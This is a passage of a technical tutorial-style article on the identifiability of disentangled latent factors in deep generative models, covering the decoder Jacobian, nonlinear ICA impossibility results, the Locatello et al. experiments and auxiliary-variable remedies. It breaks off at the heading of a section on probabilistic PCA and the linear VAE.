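# Identifiability of disentangled latent factors in deep generative models and the role of the decoder Jacobian

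## Latent factors, decoders and the Jacobian

A deep generative model is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent coordinates z = (z₁, …, z_d), into a data point x, such as an image. An image x has n entries, one for each pixel, and n is usually far larger than d. The function g in x = g(z) is called the decoder, or generator. The model produces a new image by drawing z at random from a distribution p(z) and applying g. The resulting distribution over images is the pushforward density, and training adjusts g to make this distribution resemble that of the real data.

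Latent coordinates are disentangled when each one controls a single factor of the data, such as an object's position or size. The factors are identifiable when every model that fits the data has the same ones. Fitting the data guarantees neither property, because a decoder can reproduce a data set perfectly even if its coordinates mix the factors. Since about 2018, some researchers have studied whether assumptions about the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, can guarantee both properties.

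*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a widely used toy dataset. Each image shows one white shape (a square, an ellipse or a heart) in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. The true decoder is the program that draws the images, and the true latent factors are its settings. A model trained only on the images is not given these settings, and the question is whether its coordinates correspond to them anyway.

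### Three meanings of "disentangled"

The term "disentanglement" has no agreed definition. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call it "vague and not very well defined" in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, and it refers to at least three different ideas.

Disentanglement can be defined in three ways. The first is a match with named factors, where someone lists what varies in the data (size, rotation, position) and checks that each latent coordinate tracks one item on the list. The second is statistical independence, where knowing one coordinate gives no information about the others, so that p(z) = p₁(z₁)⋯p_d(z_d). *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that many researchers regard independence as a good starting point. Independence is also practical because it needs no labels. The third is separate influence,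 where each coordinate changes the data in its own way, even if the coordinates are statistically dependent. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors this way, by how they act on the observations, and points out that the result need not agree with a definition based on statistical independence.

On dSprites the named factors are also independent, because every combination occurs equally often. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, object that common definitions and scores assume independent factors, although real factors rarely are. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, observe that hair length and gender are different properties of a face but correlate. A model constrained to independent coordinates would have to replace at least one of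 them with something else. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) uses a causal definition under which correlated features can count as disentangled. It relies on independent support, a weaker property than independence, which means that any value of one feature can occur with any value of another, even if some pairings are rare. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, where high places are mostly cold but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

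Independence can also hold for the wrong coordinates. Suppose a sprite's horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Its positions along the two diagonals are then independent Gaussians too, so the distribution gives no reason to prefer the horizontal and vertical pair, which a person would name, over the diagonal pair.

Simon and colleagues use an example to show that independence and separate influence are different properties. A ball lies somewhere on a field, and its position can be given either as (x, y) or as a distance r from the centre and an angle θ. Both descriptions have separate influence in a strong sense, because at every point changing each of the two numbers moves the ball in perpendicular directions. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent but r and θ are not. If the field is a disc,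 r and θ are independent but x and y are not, since a large x leaves little room for y. If the position follows a round Gaussian, the coordinates in each pair are independent, so we can't use either independence or perpendicular influence to choose between the two descriptions.

### Identifiability

Identifiability is an older idea from statistics. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the textbook definition: a model is identifiable if any two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations are equal. In their coin example, if the parameter is the probability of heads, we can estimate it accurately with enough flips. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so infinitely many pairs (μ, σ) fit equally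 well, and neither more flips nor a better estimation method can distinguish them.

For latent factors this definition is too strict. It hardly matters if one model lists size before position and another does the opposite, or if one measures size on a logarithmic scale. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, therefore define identifiability up to such changes. Take a class of admissible models, each a pair (g, p) of an invertible decoder and a latent distribution, and write g₊p for the pushforward density. The class is identifiable if, for any two of its members (g, p) and (g̃, p̃),

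g₊p = g̃₊p̃  implies  g̃⁻¹ ∘ g = P ∘ h,

where P reorders the coordinates and h(z) = (h₁(z₁), …, h_d(z_d)) applies an invertible function to each coordinate on its own. The composite g̃⁻¹ ∘ g works as a dictionary between the two models: it takes the latent vector that one of them assigns to an image and returns the vector that the other assigns to the same image. In linear models h amounts to multiplying each coordinate by a constant. With nonlinear decoders one has to tolerate any stretching of a coordinate's own scale, because independent coordinates stay independent however one stretches each of them.

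A model is a spurious solution if it fits the data distribution exactly but the map between its latents and the true ones mixes coordinates. Such solutions always exist when decoders are unrestricted, so identifiability requires restricting the model class. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) shows that the maps that remain possible are those in the intersection of two sets: the transformations that turn one admissible latent distribution into another, and the transformations g̃⁻¹ ∘ g built from two admissible decoders g and g̃. Assumptions about p(z), such as non-Gaussian coordinates, shrink the first set, and assumptions about the decoder Jacobian shrink the second.

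Two groups could train the same network on the sprites from different random starting weights and both get a perfect fit. Coordinate 2 might move the shape to the right in both models but shrink it in only one. The groups could then publish conflicting lists of "the factors of the data", and no image could show which list was correct. Matthes and colleagues say this is why a lack of identifiability undermines interpretability and transfer to new tasks.

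How much identifiability a model needs depends on its use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate this with a model whose latent space can be rotated without changing the data distribution. A task that depends only on a latent vector's distance from the origin gives the same answer in every rotated version, but shifting a single coordinate and redrawing the image gives results that depend on the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues also concede that the evidence for identifiability's usefulness is inconclusive when the coordinates only feed a later classifier and nobody tries to interpret them. And because identifiability is defined for the exact data distribution, it does not guarantee what a network learns from a finite sample.

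### The Jacobian and its singular value decomposition

The partial derivative ∂g/∂z_i is a vector with one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which that pixel changes as the latent coordinate z_i changes and the others stay fixed. These vectors are the columns of the n × d Jacobian matrix J, which generally varies with z. For a white sprite with soft edges on a darker background (a hard-edged sprite has no derivatives), the column for horizontal position is positive along the leading edge, where pixels brighten, negative along the trailing edge, where they darken, and zero elsewhere.

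JᵀJ is a small d × d matrix whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of columns i and j of J. The diagonal holds the squared lengths of the columns, which measure how strongly each coordinate affects the image. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates change the image in the same direction. If these entries are zero at every z, the decoder has column orthogonality, the condition that Gresele et al. and Simon et al. use to make "separate influence" precise.

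Column orthogonality is a strong requirement that even horizontal and vertical position, which anyone would name as separate factors, can violate. When a thin, bright ellipse has its long axis running from lower left to upper right, moving it right brightens pixels along its lower-right flank and darkens pixels along its upper-left flank. Moving it up does nearly the reverse, so the two Jacobian columns are close to being negatives of each other. If the ellipse is upright, the products of the columns' entries cancel when summed, and the columns are orthogonal.

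The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a fuller picture. It writes

J = U S Vᵀ.

The columns v₁, …, v_d of V are perpendicular unit directions in latent space, and the columns u₁, …, u_d of U are perpendicular unit directions in data space. S is diagonal, and its non-negative diagonal entries s₁, …, s_d are the singular values. These satisfy J v_i = s_i u_i, so a small step along v_i moves the data along u_i by s_i times the length of the step. A tiny ball around z thus becomes a tiny ellipsoid around g(z), with the directions v_i in the ball mapped to the ellipsoid's axes along u_i and stretched by s_i. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, treats V as a local coordinate system for latent space and U as one for the surface on which the images lie. Between these coordinate systems, the decoder only stretches each coordinate by its own s_i.

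Substituting the decomposition gives JᵀJ = V S² Vᵀ. If the singular values are all different, this matrix is diagonal exactly when the v_i are the latent coordinate axes, up to order and sign, a condition called axis alignment. If two singular values are equal, the ellipsoid has a circular cross-section and the corresponding two v_i can be rotated within the plane they span, so V is no longer unique. The decoder multiplies small volumes by s₁s₂⋯s_d, so the pushforward density at g(z), measured along the surface of images, is p(z) divided by that product.

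### Two worked examples

The linear decoder x₁ = 3z₁, x₂ = 4z₁ + 5z₂ has the same Jacobian A everywhere, with columns (3, 4) and (0, 5). Each column has length 5 and their dot product is 20, so AᵀA has 25 on the diagonal and 20 off it. Its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the singular values of A are √45 ≈ 6.7 and √5 ≈ 2.2. The right singular vectors v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 lie at 45 degrees to the latent axes and map to the perpendicular data directions u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. Moving the data along either u₁ or u₂ therefore requires changing both latent coordinates.

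Rotating the latent space so that its axes lie along v₁ and v₂ gives a new decoder B = AV, with columns (3, 9)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2, whose dot product is zero. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, A and B produce exactly the same data distribution, a Gaussian in which x₁ has variance 9, x₂ has variance 41 and their covariance is 12. Statisticians have known this ambiguity for decades as the factor rotation problem. Requiring orthogonal columns resolves the ambiguity, because B is then the only linear decoder that fits, up to the order and sign of its columns. But if A generated the data, the true factors are A's coordinates, and B is a spurious solution even though it is unique.

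The ball on the field supplies a nonlinear case, which Gresele and colleagues work through in detail. The decoder is

g(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ).

Differentiating with respect to r gives the column (cos θ, sin θ), which points away from the centre. Differentiating with respect to θ gives (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which points around it. Their dot product is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0, their lengths are 1 and r, and so

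JᵀJ = diag(1, r²).

The Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at every point. Its singular values are 1 and r, and its right singular vectors are the r and θ axes, except at r = 1, where the singular values are equal and these vectors are not unique. At r = 0 the second singular value is zero, because changing the angle there does not move the ball. Unlike a rotation or rescaling, this map has a θ column whose length depends on r. The same small change in angle moves a ball that is ten metres from the centre ten times as far as one that is one metre away. Maps whose Jacobian columns are orthogonal, with lengths that differ from each other and vary from point to point, are called orthogonal coordinate maps.

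The varying length affects the density of the data. Even when r is uniform between 0 and R and θ is uniform over the circle, the density at distance r from the centre is 1/(2πRr), so the points are concentrated near the centre.

### Autoencoders, adversarial networks and flows

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains a decoder together with an encoder, a network that estimates which z could have produced a given x. The encoder's output is a probability distribution q(z|x), the approximate posterior, and the distribution p(z) from which one samples new images is the prior, normally a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), so called because it never exceeds the log-probability of the data under the model:

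E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction of x from the encoder's z. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalises posteriors that differ from the prior. The β-VAE variant multiplies this penalty by a constant β, usually above 1. Most VAEs restrict q(z|x) to a Gaussian with no correlation between coordinates, called a diagonal posterior. Allen notes that practitioners commonly chose it to save computation. The independent prior describes how z varies across all images, whereas the diagonal posterior describes the uncertainty about z for one image and restricts the axes of that uncertainty to be parallel to the latent axes.

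A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator but no encoder. A classifier learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the classifier mistakes for real. In effect, this training reduces an approximate distance between the generator's pushforward density and the data distribution without computing either density. A GAN has no posterior, diagonal or otherwise, and Allen observes that a standard GAN does not disentangle automatically, though penalties on the generator's derivatives can make it do so.

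A normalizing flow is an invertible network, usually with as many latent coordinates as data dimensions. Invertibility makes the likelihood exact. If h = g⁻¹ maps data to latents, then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂h/∂x|,

and the last term equals −(log s₁ + … + log s_d) in terms of the decoder's singular values. U and V do not appear in it. With a standard Gaussian prior, rotating the latent space leaves log p(z) unchanged as well, so maximum likelihood gives a flow no reason to align its axes with anything. Simon and colleagues report that flows in their standard form do fit data well without disentangling them.

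### Scores

Researchers measure how well a trained model has recovered the factors by comparing its coordinates with known factors, which mostly confines them to synthetic data. For each true factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues takes the two latent coordinates that carry the most information about it and subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger. Dividing this gap by the factor's entropy and averaging over factors gives a score between 0 and 1. If two coordinates are an even mixture of two factors, as with the diagonals above, they carry equal information about each factor and the gap is zero. In practice the information has to be estimated; *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) does so by sorting 10,000 points into 20 bins per coordinate. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out that MIG does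 not directly penalise a coordinate that carries several factors at once. In principle a single coordinate could encode both size and rotation and get the full score for each.

DCI, a set of three scores, covers this case. As *DCI-ES* (2022) describes, one trains a model to predict the true factors from the latent coordinates and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement (D) is high when a coordinate matters for only one factor, completeness (C) is high when a factor needs only one coordinate, and informativeness (I) measures the accuracy of the predictions.

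The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each recovered coordinate with a true factor so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. Gresele and colleagues compute it from ranks, so stretching a coordinate's scale does not lower the score. They also introduce a nonlinear Amari distance, which multiplies the learned encoder's Jacobian by the true decoder's Jacobian and measures how far the product is from having a single non-zero entry in each row and column. The distance is 0 for a perfect recovery and 4 for two factors mixed by a 45-degree rotation. Because it requires the true decoder's derivatives as well as the true factors, it suits only experiments in which the researchers built the decoder themselves.

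## Why data alone do not fix the factors: results of 1999 and 2019

We can recover latent factors from data under mild conditions if we allow only linear decoders, but recovery is impossible if we allow arbitrary nonlinear ones, even when the factors are independent and we have unlimited data.

The linear problem comes from signal processing. Several people talk at once, several microphones each record a different mixture of their voices, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. Independent component analysis (ICA) attempts this by searching for coordinates that are statistically independent. In ICA, the latent factors are called "sources" and the decoder is called a "mixing function".

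### Linear mixing

Linear ICA assumes that x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the coordinates of z are independent. If at most one coordinate of z is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) states this standard theorem and credits it to Comon. In their review, Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the result further back, to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

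A two-dimensional example shows why Gaussians are the exception. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform, the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are dependent because the vertical coordinate can take only one value at the right-hand corner but a wide range of values in the middle. We can therefore find the original orientation, up to quarter turns and reflections, by looking for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent. This doesn't work for two independent Gaussians with equal variance, because their round cloud of points has the same distribution after any rotation.

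Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The covariance matrix fully determines a zero-mean Gaussian and has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, whereas A has d². For d = 2, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so the angle of rotation remains undetermined.

The review also gives a short proof of the theorem. After rescaling the data so that its covariance matrix is the identity, we can take A to be orthogonal. Suppose that z and x = Az both have independent coordinates, so that both are candidate solutions. The log-density of x is then a sum of functions of one coordinate each, and its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal everywhere. A change of variables shows that this matrix equals

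A D Aᵀ,

where D is diagonal with entries (log p_i)″(z_i). For standard Gaussians every entry of D is −1, so A D Aᵀ is diagonal whatever the rotation A. For a non-Gaussian coordinate the second derivative varies with z_i, so we can choose a point at which all the entries of D are different. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has unique eigenvectors up to order and sign, which forces the columns of A to be the coordinate axes. One Gaussian coordinate does no harm, because we can choose the other entries to differ from its constant one.

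As the review points out, VAEs and GANs with Gaussian latents have this rotation problem in addition to any problems that nonlinearity creates.

### The Darmois construction

When the decoder is nonlinear, non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the space of mixing functions is limited. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in the standard textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, therefore distinguish finding some independent coordinates, which is always possible, from finding the original factors, which requires further information. In the linear case, the two tasks coincide.

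The problem has a simple discrete version in dSprites. Suppose we shuffle the labels, so that each image receives another image's combination of shape, size, rotation and position. Every combination still occurs exactly once, so the shuffled "factors" are as independent as the real ones. Requiring the decoder to be smooth would rule out a random shuffle, which is very jagged, but it would not rule out every wrong solution, because some are smooth.

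Darmois published a way to construct them in 1952. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Let y₁ be the rank of x₁ in the whole population, so y₁ is 0.3 if 30% of data points have a smaller first coordinate. Let y₂ be the rank of x₂ among the points with the same x₁. Ranks of a continuous variable are uniform between 0 and 1, so y₂ is uniform within every group of points that share an x₁. The two new coordinates are therefore independent. With more variables, y_i is the rank of x_i among the points that share all the earlier coordinates. The textbook compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

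Suppose two lamps have independent brightnesses z₁ and z₂, both uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe their sum and difference:

x₁ = z₁ + z₂,  x₂ = z₁ − z₂.

When the total is at most 1, working out the two ranks gives

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2,  y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

The first coordinate, y₁, depends only on the total brightness. The second, y₂, is lamp 1's share of that total when the total is at most 1, and lamp 2's share of the dimming below full brightness when it is above 1. Brightening lamp 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, with lamp 2 fixed at 0.4, changes y₁ from 0.18 to 0.32 and y₂ from 0.33 to 0.5. Each new coordinate therefore depends on both lamps. But the map from z to y has a Jacobian determinant of −1, so it preserves areas, and y is uniform on the unit square, like z.

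These data satisfy the conditions of the linear theorem, so linear ICA would recover the two lamps. If we allow nonlinear decoders, a model with the coordinates "total" and "share" fits exactly as well. These coordinates also have a sensible interpretation, so we could not reject the model as unnatural.

The construction also has many variants. Ranking x₂ before x₁ generally gives different coordinates, and so does applying an invertible linear map to the data before ranking. Since y₁ is only a rescaled version of x₁, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as an "absurd case". In an image model, the brightness of the top left pixel could be a "factor of variation". Choosing a particular distribution for the latents does not remove the ambiguity, because one can stretch each y_i separately to give it any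 continuous distribution. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction produces independent coordinates even if the true factors were dependent. Finding independent coordinates is therefore no evidence that the data came from independent factors.

The textbook reports a counting argument by Lin that relates the problem to the Jacobian. In a linear model, the second derivatives of the log-density at each data point give equations for the same matrix A, and two points are enough to solve for it. A smooth nonlinear decoder is approximately linear near any one point, but its Jacobian may vary from point to point. The equations at a single point leave d(d − 1)/2 numbers undetermined, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions.

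### A rotation that depends on the radius

Another construction starts from the true factors and scrambles them without changing their distribution. We can take the factors to be uniform on the unit cube, since replacing each coordinate by its rank achieves this without mixing anything. Buchholz and colleagues credit the following map to the 1999 paper. Choose a centre a inside the cube and define

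h(z) = a + R(|z − a|)(z − a),

where R(r) is a rotation matrix that changes smoothly with the distance r from a and equals the identity once r reaches the distance from a to the nearest face.

In two dimensions with a = (0.5, 0.5), h takes a point with polar coordinates (r, θ) around the centre to (r, θ + φ(r)), where φ(r) is the angle of rotation at that radius. The matrix of derivatives in polar coordinates has rows (1, 0) and (φ′(r), 1), so its determinant is 1. Since each point also stays at the same radius, h preserves area. It also maps the square onto itself, so it preserves the uniform distribution.

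Suppose the angle is 45 degrees for every r up to 0.25 and then falls smoothly to zero at r = 0.5. The map leaves the corners of the square where they are but takes the point (0.75, 0.5) to about (0.68, 0.68). Increasing z₁ alone from the centre therefore changes both new coordinates equally. Rotating the whole square by 45 degrees would push its corners outside and change the distribution, which is why linear ICA can detect it. This map keeps every point inside the square because the rotation has fallen to zero by the time it reaches the edges.

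If g is the true decoder, composing it with the swirl h gives another smooth, invertible decoder, g ∘ h, that generates the same data distribution from the same latent distribution. We can make the swirl's angle as small as we like, so some spurious solutions are arbitrarily close to the true one, and composing swirls around different centres produces many more. Buchholz and colleagues also note that all these solutions can match the true decoder near the boundary of the cube. Labelling every image in which a factor is close to its smallest or largest value would therefore still leave the coordinates of the other images ambiguous.

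### Training for independence

Deep generative models revived interest in the problem. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which gives the KL penalty in the ELBO a weight β above 1. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain the reasoning behind it and several successors. Averaged over the data, the penalty is the sum of two quantities:

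I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much the latent vector reveals about the image. The aggregated posterior q(z) is the distribution obtained by encoding every image, drawing a latent vector for each and pooling the results. A larger β therefore limits how much information the latents can carry and pushes q(z) towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent. Burgess and colleagues argued that a model with limited capacity has to concentrate on whichever factor most reduces the reconstruction error. Their variant, AnnealedVAE, gradually raises the capacity during training so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

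Kim and Mnih objected in 2018 that penalising the mutual information is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty on the total correlation,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)⋯q(z_d)),

which is zero exactly when the coordinates of the aggregated posterior are independent. To estimate it, they train a classifier to distinguish latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. The β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, penalises the same quantity but estimates it directly from samples, with some bias. Two further methods, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, penalise correlations between coordinates. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means and DIP-VAE-II applies it to sampled latent vectors.

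The 1999 result already implies that independent coordinates need not be the true factors, despite the hope that they would be. In the lamp example, the total correlation is zero for the two brightnesses, for the total and the share, and for any swirled version of either pair. If these models often find meaningful factors anyway, something besides independence must favour those factors; Buchholz and colleagues point to work showing that VAE training promotes orthogonal Jacobian columns.

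### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues, who presented their paper at a conference in 2019, made the objection precise for disentanglement. Their theorem concerns any latent vector z with at least two coordinates and a density of the form p(z) = p₁(z₁)⋯p_d(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many invertible maps f from the latent space to itself such that

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
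- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second condition means that changing any one of the old coordinates changes all of the new ones. Locatello and colleagues call two such sets of coordinates completely entangled.

The proof reduces every case to the rotation of a Gaussian. First replace each coordinate by its rank, which makes it uniform, and then apply the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which makes it Gaussian. Writing F_i for the distribution function of z_i and Φ for that of a standard Gaussian, the combined map is

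G(z) = (Φ⁻¹(F₁(z₁)), …, Φ⁻¹(F_d(z_d))).

It stretches each coordinate separately and mixes nothing. Next multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries, which leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. Finally undo the stretching, so that

f = G⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ G.

By the chain rule, ∂f_i/∂z_j is A_ij times two non-zero factors that come from stretching single coordinates, so it is non-zero. Locatello and colleagues obtain infinitely many suitable matrices by using reflections A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry has square α, between 0 and 0.5, and whose other entries are all equal.

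For d = 2 and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). If both factors are uniform on (0, 1), the point (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to the Gaussian point (0, 0), which A leaves in place. The point (0.5, 0.9) corresponds to (0, 1.28). A maps this to (−1.03, −0.77), and undoing the stretching gives about (0.15, 0.22). Raising only the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore lowers both new coordinates.

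Suppose a method finds a representation that matches z perfectly. The same images could have come from a model whose true factors are f(z) and whose decoder is g ∘ f⁻¹, and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors. Since the two models generate identical data, a method that uses only the data must fail for at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion will not surprise readers who know the ICA literature, and cite the 1999 paper for similar results. They present their explicit construction of completely entangled latent spaces as the main novelty. Unlike the Darmois construction, their map f preserves the model's independent prior, whatever it is, and requires no conditional distributions. They prove the theorem only for independent coordinates but expect it to extend further. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*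 (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues prove that a deep latent-variable model with any fixed prior p(z), independent or not, is unidentifiable. Replacing a VAE's Gaussian prior with a more elaborate fixed prior therefore does not make the model identifiable.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary decoders cannot show how well particular networks work on particular images, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, which would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor of the time. They compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which fix the initial weights and other random choices in training. Four of the seven datasets were dSprites and its variants with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds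 and backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The other three were sets of object images (Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D). All models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates, and the researchers scored them with six measures, including MIG and the disentanglement part of DCI.

Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of latent vectors sampled from the encoder, as intended. However, practitioners normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, without the added noise, and the total correlation of the means generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it penalises correlations between the means directly. A low total correlation between sampled coordinates during training therefore does not guarantee that the means are uncorrelated.

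Disentanglement itself depended heavily on the random seed. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in a model's score, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The researchers attributed the remaining 41% to the seed. The choice of method mattered slightly less than the seed, and no method was consistently better than the others. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

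Without the true factors, one cannot compute the disentanglement scores, so one cannot deal with this variation by training 50 models and picking the best. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the ELBO and the total correlation. Some were correlated with the disentanglement scores in some cases, but not consistently enough for a practitioner to rely on them.

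They also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen on a labelled dataset could be reused on an unlabelled one. Each trial compared a model using the chosen settings with a randomly selected model. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same and only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset with the same score, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when both the dataset and the score changed. Even with good settings, one cannot tell which individual runs have succeeded.

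The disentanglement scores are an imperfect guide. All except Modularity were correlated with each other, but the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, adds that the measures can differ on what counts as disentangled. The experiment also did not confirm that disentanglement makes later learning more efficient. To measure efficiency, the researchers took each model and divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio. The researchers caution that models that do not disentangle reliably are a poor test of the benefits of disentanglement.

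Every model in the comparison used the same decoder architecture and an encoder with a diagonal posterior. The 37% therefore measures the effect of changing the penalty with these other inductive biases held fixed, and cannot be used to estimate how much they contributed to the scores. A study that varied the posterior or the decoder could have found larger differences. The researchers also note that they fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

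### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out recovery for arbitrary decoders, because its argument needs both g and g ∘ f⁻¹ to be admissible. The argument does not apply if we restrict the decoders to exclude g ∘ f⁻¹, and they note that disentanglement can still be possible in practice. They stress that the restriction must select a particular set of solutions and that those solutions must match how the data arose. Requiring orthogonal columns in the linear example with A and B met only the first condition, because it selected a unique but wrong decoder.

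Linear ICA is the oldest restriction that works, and researchers have found less severe ones. The textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes post-nonlinear mixtures, in which the factors mix linearly and each sensor then distorts its own reading:

x_i = f_i(a_i1 z₁ + … + a_id z_d).

Under weak conditions, the factors are identifiable here up to order, sign and scale. A microphone that compresses loud sounds fits this description, though the book calls the assumption restrictive and somewhat arbitrary in more general situations. The 1999 paper also contained a positive identifiability result for conformal maps in two dimensions.

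Requiring the columns of the decoder Jacobian to be orthogonal would exclude the spurious solution in the lamp example. The true decoder has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. For totals up to 1, the spurious decoder, which maps y₁ and y₂ to the same observations, has columns with dot product 2(2y₂ − 1), which is zero only when the two lamps are equally bright.

Another escape leaves the decoder almost unrestricted and adds information about the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues suppose that every data point x comes with an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The factors must be independent given u,

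p(z|u) = p₁(z₁|u)⋯p_d(z_d|u),

and their distributions must change with u. A spurious map now has to keep the factors independent for every value of u at once. Suppose two factors are Gaussian with equal variances in one part of a recording, and in another part the first varies much more than the second. A 45-degree rotation has no effect on the round cloud in the first part, but in the second part it turns an elongated cloud sideways and makes the coordinates correlated.

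The review by Hyvärinen and colleagues sketches why this works with nonlinear decoders. In the simplest version, the log-density of factor i in segment u of the data is b_i(z_i) + λ_{u,i} q_i(z_i), up to a constant, where q_i and b_i are fixed functions and only the number λ_{u,i} varies between segments. The log-density of a data point also includes the log-determinant of the encoder's Jacobian, which is unknown. But the decoder is the same in every segment, so subtracting the log-density in segment 0 removes this term along with every b_i. Apart from constants, what is left is

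Σ_i (λ_{u,i} − λ_{0,i}) q_i(z_i).

Two models that fit the data must give the same value for this sum at every x and in every segment. If there are more segments than factors and the λ values vary enough, solving these equations shows that the q_i(z_i) of one model are linear combinations of those of the other. This reduces the nonlinear ambiguity to a linear one, which linear ICA can resolve.

Khemakhem and colleagues show that for many families of distributions the remaining linear map is only a reordering. The exceptions are, roughly, families in which u changes only the mean of each factor. When the map is a reordering, one recovers each q_i(z_i), which may contain less information than z_i. For example, if only the variance of a zero-mean Gaussian changes, q_i(z_i) is z_i², so the sign of z_i is lost. Khemakhem and colleagues build the assumption into a VAE by letting the prior depend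 on u, and call the result the identifiable VAE (iVAE). On synthetic data, the iVAE closely approximated the true joint distribution of observations and latents, whereas an ordinary, unidentifiable VAE did not.

The method requires a value of u for every data point, and the factors' distributions must vary with u in enough different ways. Time can serve as u in recordings and video, but a collection of separate, unlabelled images has no such variable.

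## How variational autoencoders came to align with the axes, 2018 to 2021

A β-VAE trained on separate, unlabelled images has no auxiliary variable, and its Gaussian prior does not rule out rotated solutions. Even so, single coordinates of trained β-VAEs often follow single factors, such as the direction a face is turned. In 2018 Burgess and colleagues suspected that the diagonal posterior was responsible. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) gave a mathematical argument for this in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The "accident" in their title is that people probably did not choose the diagonal posterior to produce disentanglement. The effect is easiest to see in linear models, where we can calculate everything exactly.

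### Probabilistic PCA and the linear VAE

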